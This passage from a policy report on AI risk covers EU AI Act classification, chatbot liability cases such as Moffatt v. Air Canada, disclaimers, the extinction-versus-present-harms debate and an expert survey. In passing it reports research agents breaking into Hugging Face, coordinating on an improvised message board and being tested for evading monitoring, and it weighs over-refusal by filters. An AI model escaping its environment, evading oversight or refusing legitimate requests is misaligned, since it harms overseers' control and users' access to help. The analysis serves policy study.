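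- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Companies that sign the code must give the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria, as Stelling and colleagues explain. California's SB-53 also requires large developers to publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. A company's voluntary promise from 2024 can therefore now have legal consequences, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

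The Act fits some of the cases discussed so far better than others. The table treats them all as if they had happened in the EU under the full set of rules.

| Case | Likely place in the Act |
|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Systemic risk, unless the exemption for research applies |
| Phishing emails from a general-purpose model | No clear tier |
| Grok's sexualised images | Partly banned since December 2026 |
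| The agent's post about Scott Shambaugh | No clear tier |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | High-risk where it was meant to influence votes |
| A general chatbot's advice about a headache | No high-risk duties unless the system is intended for a listed medical use |
| Invented cases in *Mata* | None; the high-risk tier covers research tools for judges, not for lawyers |
| Advice on tax-free savings | None; credit scoring is high-risk, but investment advice is not |

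Most of the harmful errors in honest use therefore fall outside the high-risk tier. Chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with AI, and the developer of the underlying model may have systemic-risk duties, but neither requirement sets a standard for an individual answer about a headache or a pension. National laws on medicine, consumer protection and financial advice still apply. Ordinary fraud law is the main legal remedy for phishing emails, though the ban on harmful manipulation might cover a tool built specifically for scams.

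The Act's coverage of the break-in at Hugging Face is less clear. The break-in involved two of the code's four risks, but nearly all the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. California's law requires frameworks to cover internal deployments, so it better fits an accident inside a developer's own network.

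A company can also influence how the Act classifies its product, because classification depends largely on the system's intended purpose, which includes what the provider writes in its instructions and advertising. A chatbot marketed for diagnosing illness could count as a medical device, but it is more likely to escape medical device rules if its maker consistently says it is not for diagnosis, even if millions of people use it for that.

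### Air Canada's chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He did so, but the airline refused because its policy, stated on a page the chatbot had linked to in its answer, did not allow applications after travel.

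Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one page was right and another wrong. He received about C$812, including interest and fees.

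The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot may not have been a large language model, since Moffatt used it before ChatGPT's release. But the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on the technology, so a bank whose chatbot misstates the bank's fees would be in much the same position.

The Air Canada case is less helpful to someone whom ChatGPT misleads about a painkiller. Air Canada was describing its own fares to its own customer and could easily have checked the answer against its policy. OpenAI cannot check every answer about medicine this way. A court would have to decide how much care OpenAI owes to users who can ask about anything.

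### Chatbots that pose as professionals

Several American states have passed narrower laws. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a briefing by the law firm Baker Donelson, describes California's AB 489, which took effect in January 2026. The law prohibits developers and deployers from using terms that falsely suggest an AI product has a medical licence, for example by implying that a doctor or nurse operates it. OpenAI's new rule against claiming credentials is similar but covers every profession.

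Such laws address misplaced trust. People have good reason to rely more on a nurse than on a website, so a chatbot's false claim to be a nurse could make a wrong answer more dangerous. But AB 489 would not apply if the chatbot gave the same wrong answer about ibuprofen without claiming to be anyone.

Illinois goes further for mental health with a 2025 law that prohibits therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides the service and restricts chatbots from recommending treatment independently. Nevada and Utah have also banned or strictly regulated therapy chatbots. Such a ban prevents bad therapy from chatbots, but it may also leave some people without therapy.

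Another California law, AB 3030, requires health providers to include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human in any AI-generated patient message that contains clinical information, unless a licensed professional has read and approved the message. Human review protects patients better because a nurse can correct a wrong dose, which patients given only a disclaimer would have to notice themselves.

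### Whom disclaimers protect

Brenda Leong, a lawyer at ZwillGen, told Bloomberg Government that people have some responsibility to understand that the machine is "definitely not your lawyer, your doctor, or your financial adviser". She also said that OpenAI intended in 2025 to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user. Baker Donelson and Legal IT Insider's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT’s usage policy to preclude legal advice* both described the change to OpenAI's usage policy as essentially an attempt to limit liability.

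A disclaimer can protect some users while also helping the company deflect blame for harm to the rest. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot about a drug, and 200 get a dangerous answer that they would act on. If a warning persuades 10% of those 200 to check with a pharmacist first, it protects 20 people. The other 180 still act on the answer, and the company can point out that it warned them. These figures are invented, but researchers could measure a warning's real effect by showing it to some users and not to others.

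General warnings appear next to both good and bad answers, so they do not help users tell the two apart. Someone who has received twenty useful answers under the same warning has little reason to take it seriously the next time. A specific warning, such as "do not take ibuprofen with a blood thinner unless your doctor has agreed", is much more useful, but the chatbot needs the correct information to give such a warning.

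The legal effect of disclaimers is uncertain. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI's wording makes malpractice claims harder, because such claims normally require some kind of agreement to give legal advice. Roberts doubted that anyone could yet say whether the wording would be a sufficient defence. *Moffatt* does not settle the question, because Air Canada referred to its contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) provide for arbitration, a private alternative to court, for users outside Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, so many disputes may never produce a public ruling.

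A disclaimer cannot remove all of a company's liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and companies cannot exclude liability under it by contract. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. However, it does not treat information as a product, so courts will have to decide whether a wrong dose from a chatbot is bad information or a defect in the software. The directive covers injury but not purely financial loss, so it would not help a saver who chose the wrong pension fund on a chatbot's advice.

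Developers accept responsibility for some of what their models produce. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) commit the company, with some exceptions, to covering customers who build on its models against claims that the output infringes someone else's intellectual property. Businesses might hesitate to buy the service without that promise. A person who asks a model about a painkiller has no comparable bargaining power, so similar protection for individual users will probably have to come from legislation or the courts.

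## The dispute over which risks should come first

Lawmakers have limited time, and a parliament that spends this year on AI agents that escape human control may not get to bad medical advice from chatbots until next year. People who worry about language models therefore argue about which risks to address first, as well as how to address them.

### The extinction statement and its critics

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories.

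Some people were suspicious of the warnings at once. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) ended with the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy. A company that warns its technology might end the world is also telling investors that the technology is powerful.

Researchers who study present harms had made their main objections two months earlier, when another group called in an open letter for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) replied that the group had ignored exploited workers, data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. It argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the products can do and draws attention away from the companies responsible for them. Margaret Mitchell,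 then at Hugging Face, told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

After the extinction statement, Alex Hanna of DAIR and the linguist Emily Bender repeated the case for focusing on the harms AI already causes, citing wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Bender still held this view in May 2026, when she called the companies' warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

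Marketing may well explain why some of the executives signed, but it does not explain why professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology did too. A company can also have a selfish reason for giving a correct warning. The charge that the signatories ignored present harms is too strong, since Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said in the press release that the world should also deal with misuse and misinformation.

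### Permanence against certainty

The best argument for putting extinction first is that nobody would be left to learn from it or make amends. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer about ibuprofen, its developer can retrain it and a court can award compensation. Hendrycks adds that few people thought about pandemics before COVID-19, and that governments should set up institutions before they need them.

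Advocates of dealing with present harms first can identify the victims, such as the women in Grok's pictures. X's restrictions also showed within days that a remedy could work. Nobody can show this so quickly for a programme to prevent extinction, because the world would probably still be here next year without it. DAIR also argues that the people most affected, such as workers traumatised by filtering models' output, should have a say in which risks come first.

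Supporters of the first view often compare expected harm, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose a government can fund only one of two programmes. One makes health advice safer and prevents 2,000 deaths a year for ten years. The other makes extinction slightly less likely over the same period. The figures below are invented, except for the world population of roughly 8 billion.

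| Programme | Assumed effect over ten years | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Safer health advice | 2,000 fewer deaths a year | 20,000 |
| Extinction prevention, hopeful estimate | Risk falls by 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Extinction prevention, middle estimate | Risk falls by 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| Extinction prevention, gloomy estimate | Risk falls by 1 in 10 million | 800 |

On the hopeful estimate, the extinction programme will almost certainly make no difference, but it prevents four times as many expected deaths as the other programme. The two would prevent the same number of expected deaths if the extinction programme lowered the probability of extinction by 1 in 400,000. If the government also counts people not yet born, which makes the number of lives at stake a hundred times larger, a reduction of 1 in 40 million is enough for the two to be equal.

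Critics reject the method because the choice of programme depends on whether it reduces the risk by 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million, and nobody can tell which. Carlsmith's estimates of the risk itself ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and the effect of any one programme on that risk is even harder to estimate. A programme could even increase the risk. Research into how agents escape, for example, might help somebody build an agent that does. And if the imagined loss is large enough, the method will rank preventing almost any imagined end of the world above funding a hospital.

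*Big bang, low bar* (2024) defends the opposite view, that a very large possible disaster deserves serious attention even when its probability is low. Defenders of this view can also point out that a government that spends nothing on preventing extinction is assuming that the programme would do less than the break-even amount, and it has no data for that either. This is a good argument against spending nothing, but it is much less help in dividing a budget, because the right share could be 5% or 95% depending on a number that nobody can measure.

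### Do the warnings distract people?

The claim that extinction warnings divert attention from present harms is easier to test, at least for the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines, with short introductions, on one of three subjects: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

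The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Participants still thought immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses were more likely.

One result suggested that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The third and largest experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, too small to distinguish from zero, so the earlier drop was probably chance.

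The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* overstated the study's findings when it concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The control group had already lived through a year of extinction warnings, so the experiments measured only the immediate effect of five more headlines. Gilardi himself drew a milder conclusion, saying that public debate shouldn't be "either-or", according to the University of Zurich.

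A voter can also worry more about extinction without worrying less about deepfakes, but money and time spent on one risk can't be spent on the other. The public might not be the right audience to study. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction messages have failed to produce lasting mobilisation, and that people are more concerned about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, the warnings may affect the public too little to distract it from other risks, but they could still influence the few officials and donors who set priorities.

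Lawmakers have acted on present harms since 2023. The United States passed the Take It Down Act, and the EU banned tools that make sexual deepfakes. But nobody knows what they would have passed without the extinction debate. A proper test of the debate's effect would compare research grants and parliamentary hearings before and after May 2023, and between funders and countries that took up the warnings and those that did not.

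### What 272 experts expected by 2030

One way to settle priorities is to ask specialists to compare the risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT repository. They found the experts through a database of researchers, colleagues' recommendations, professional networks and a self-nomination form. Each expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research.

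The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy.

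The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organizations and governments added no new AI safeguards. They then considered a future with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning sensible measures worth their cost.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
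| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Five risks stayed above 10% even with these measures: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 stayed above 5%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that under most established approaches to managing risk, a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable. The study doesn't show which measures would help, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description brief and left each expert to imagine a set of policies.

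The experts disagreed about which risk should come first. Weapons and cyberattacks was the risk they most often listed among their three greatest concerns, but only 27% listed it. Overreliance and unsafe use, which includes trusting a chatbot in a medical emergency, ranked eighth among their concerns and twentieth in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may care about things the severity scale doesn't measure. Perhaps some were thinking of harm that is common but seldom catastrophic.

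### How the panel and the definition affect the numbers

People who think a risk is trivial rarely spend years working on it, and they may also be less likely to answer a long survey about it. Suppose that, of 1,000 experts, 200 put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and 800 put it at 2%. Their average estimate is 5.6%. If half of the more worried group reply but only an eighth of the others do, there will be 100 responses from each group, and the average response will be 11%. The overall response rate in this invented example is 20%, the same as among the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track.

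Nobody knows whether the real experts divided like this, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities for extreme events than proven forecasters do. They chose specialists because a good general forecaster may not know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart.

The ranking can also depend on who rated each risk. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, so each risk had a different panel. Only 34 people claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 for a lack of transparency. The margins of error for the five most severe risks overlap, so their exact order means little.

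The broad definition of catastrophe probably matters even more. A million deaths and a loss of $100 billion count equally, although the second could build up from many small thefts. At the 2025 rate, Americans' reported losses from internet crime would pass $100 billion within five years without any single disaster. AI featured in only a small part of those losses, so this isn't a forecast, but it shows how two experts could give the same answer while picturing different events. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths instead of a million and produced probability estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

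The probabilities of the 18 risks also can't simply be added up, because the risks overlap heavily. An AI-designed virus, for example, would count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, says in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the findings are what experts think deserves attention, not a claim that these things will happen.

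The study is poor evidence for any particular percentage and no evidence about extinction itself. It gives better support for the view that specialists see serious danger in several areas at once, which is a reason not to concentrate on only one.

### Two fields that rarely mention each other

Researchers who work on catastrophic risks usually call their field AI safety, while those who work on discrimination and other present harms more often call theirs AI ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers, split almost equally between the two fields. It used a language model to score how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined ideas from both.

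Most of the papers (95.4%) did not seriously engage with the other field, and only 32 openly attacked its approach. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to make such attacks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their figure can't show that it was deliberate, since a paper on bias in loan decisions, for example, has no particular reason to discuss runaway agents. The scores are also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers' own ratings matched the model's only moderately until they read its explanations and revised some of their ratings.

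Researchers in the two fields nevertheless work on many of the same problems. Both groups study malicious use, complain that governance is inadequate, and want to explain how models reach their answers. They also share doubts about tests. About three quarters of the few papers on each side that engaged with the other field discussed what evidence a claim of safety needs. The Oxford health trial and the tests of 13 models for loss of control gave reasons for these doubts.

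Ethics researchers tend to ask who is accountable and whether a system treats people fairly, while safety researchers ask whether it is robust and what it might become capable of. But both groups would welcome regulators requiring better evidence from developers.

### Remedies that help with several risks

Some measures don't require anyone to choose which risk comes first.

| Measure | Loss of control | Malicious use | High-stakes advice |
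|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Agents that leave their test environment | Fraud campaigns and fake images | Patients hurt after following an answer |
| Outside testing | Whether agents evade monitoring | Whether a model will write phishing emails | Whether real users reach the right answer |
| Monitoring | Agents' working notes and network traffic | Accounts that send suspicious requests in bulk | Signs that a user is in a medical crisis |

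Incident reporting is probably the easiest measure for the different sides to share. OpenAI saw its agents using an improvised message board about six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, and a duty to report this might have led outsiders to ask why the tests continued. A doctor could use the same system to report a patient who got bromide poisoning after following a chatbot's advice. But the threshold for reporting would need to be much lower than the one in OpenAI's governance framework, which is 50 deaths.

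Outside testers need different skills for each risk, since someone who can assess a hacking agent may know nothing about asthma, but they all need access. OpenAI restricted what the investigators of the break-in could examine, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health at all from where they worked. A legal right to test would help both groups, particularly if the companies could not choose their testers or edit the findings. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety researchers already discuss auditing and incident reporting in many of their papers that connect safety and ethics, while ethics researchers rarely do in theirs.

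Monitoring tools that detect fraudsters' bulk requests to a chatbot also process other users' questions about subjects such as HIV or debt. People who fear that someone is reading may leave out details the chatbot needs to give a safe answer. Monitoring agents in a company's internal tests doesn't have this drawback, so there is a good case for doing much more monitoring there.

Saeri and colleagues point out that safeguards built into the model can also reduce many risks at once, because one model may serve a hacker, a propagandist and a patient. The conflicts also arise because such different people may use the same model.

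### Where the remedies conflict

Stricter refusal rules make misuse harder but also turn away honest people. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people ask a chatbot how many sleeping pills are dangerous, and ten of them want to poison somebody. Most of the others are parents, carers or people who have lost count of their own tablets. A filter that refuses 90% of the poisoners and 20% of everyone else would refuse nine poisoners and 1,998 people with a good reason to ask.

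Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on what each group does next. If poisoners can find the answer in any pharmacy leaflet, the filter achieves very little, while a child may die because a parent was delayed by ten minutes. A better response would be to give everyone the number of a poisons helpline and tell them when to call an ambulance. The balance is different for requests about making a virus more infectious, because few people need the answer and one success could kill millions. A sensible refusal policy therefore has to vary by subject. A general instruction to be more cautious would do harm in medicine and improve security very little.

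Safeguards can also shift harm from one group to another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Weidinger and colleagues' warning that methods for reducing toxic language have biased models against marginalised groups. They also cite a mathematical proof that it is harder to train a model to be both private and robust than to be either alone.

The sharpest conflict is over open-weight models. Anyone worried about terrorists or runaway agents has reason to oppose releasing the weights of the most capable models, because a developer cannot recall them. But withholding the weights lets a few companies decide who may use these models and at what price, and the experts in the MIT study gave concentration of power an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe. Open weights also let a hospital keep patients' data on its own computers and protect the hospital if a supplier changes its terms. Outside testing of each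 model before release might reduce this conflict by showing how dangerous the model is, but somebody would still have to decide how much danger to accept.
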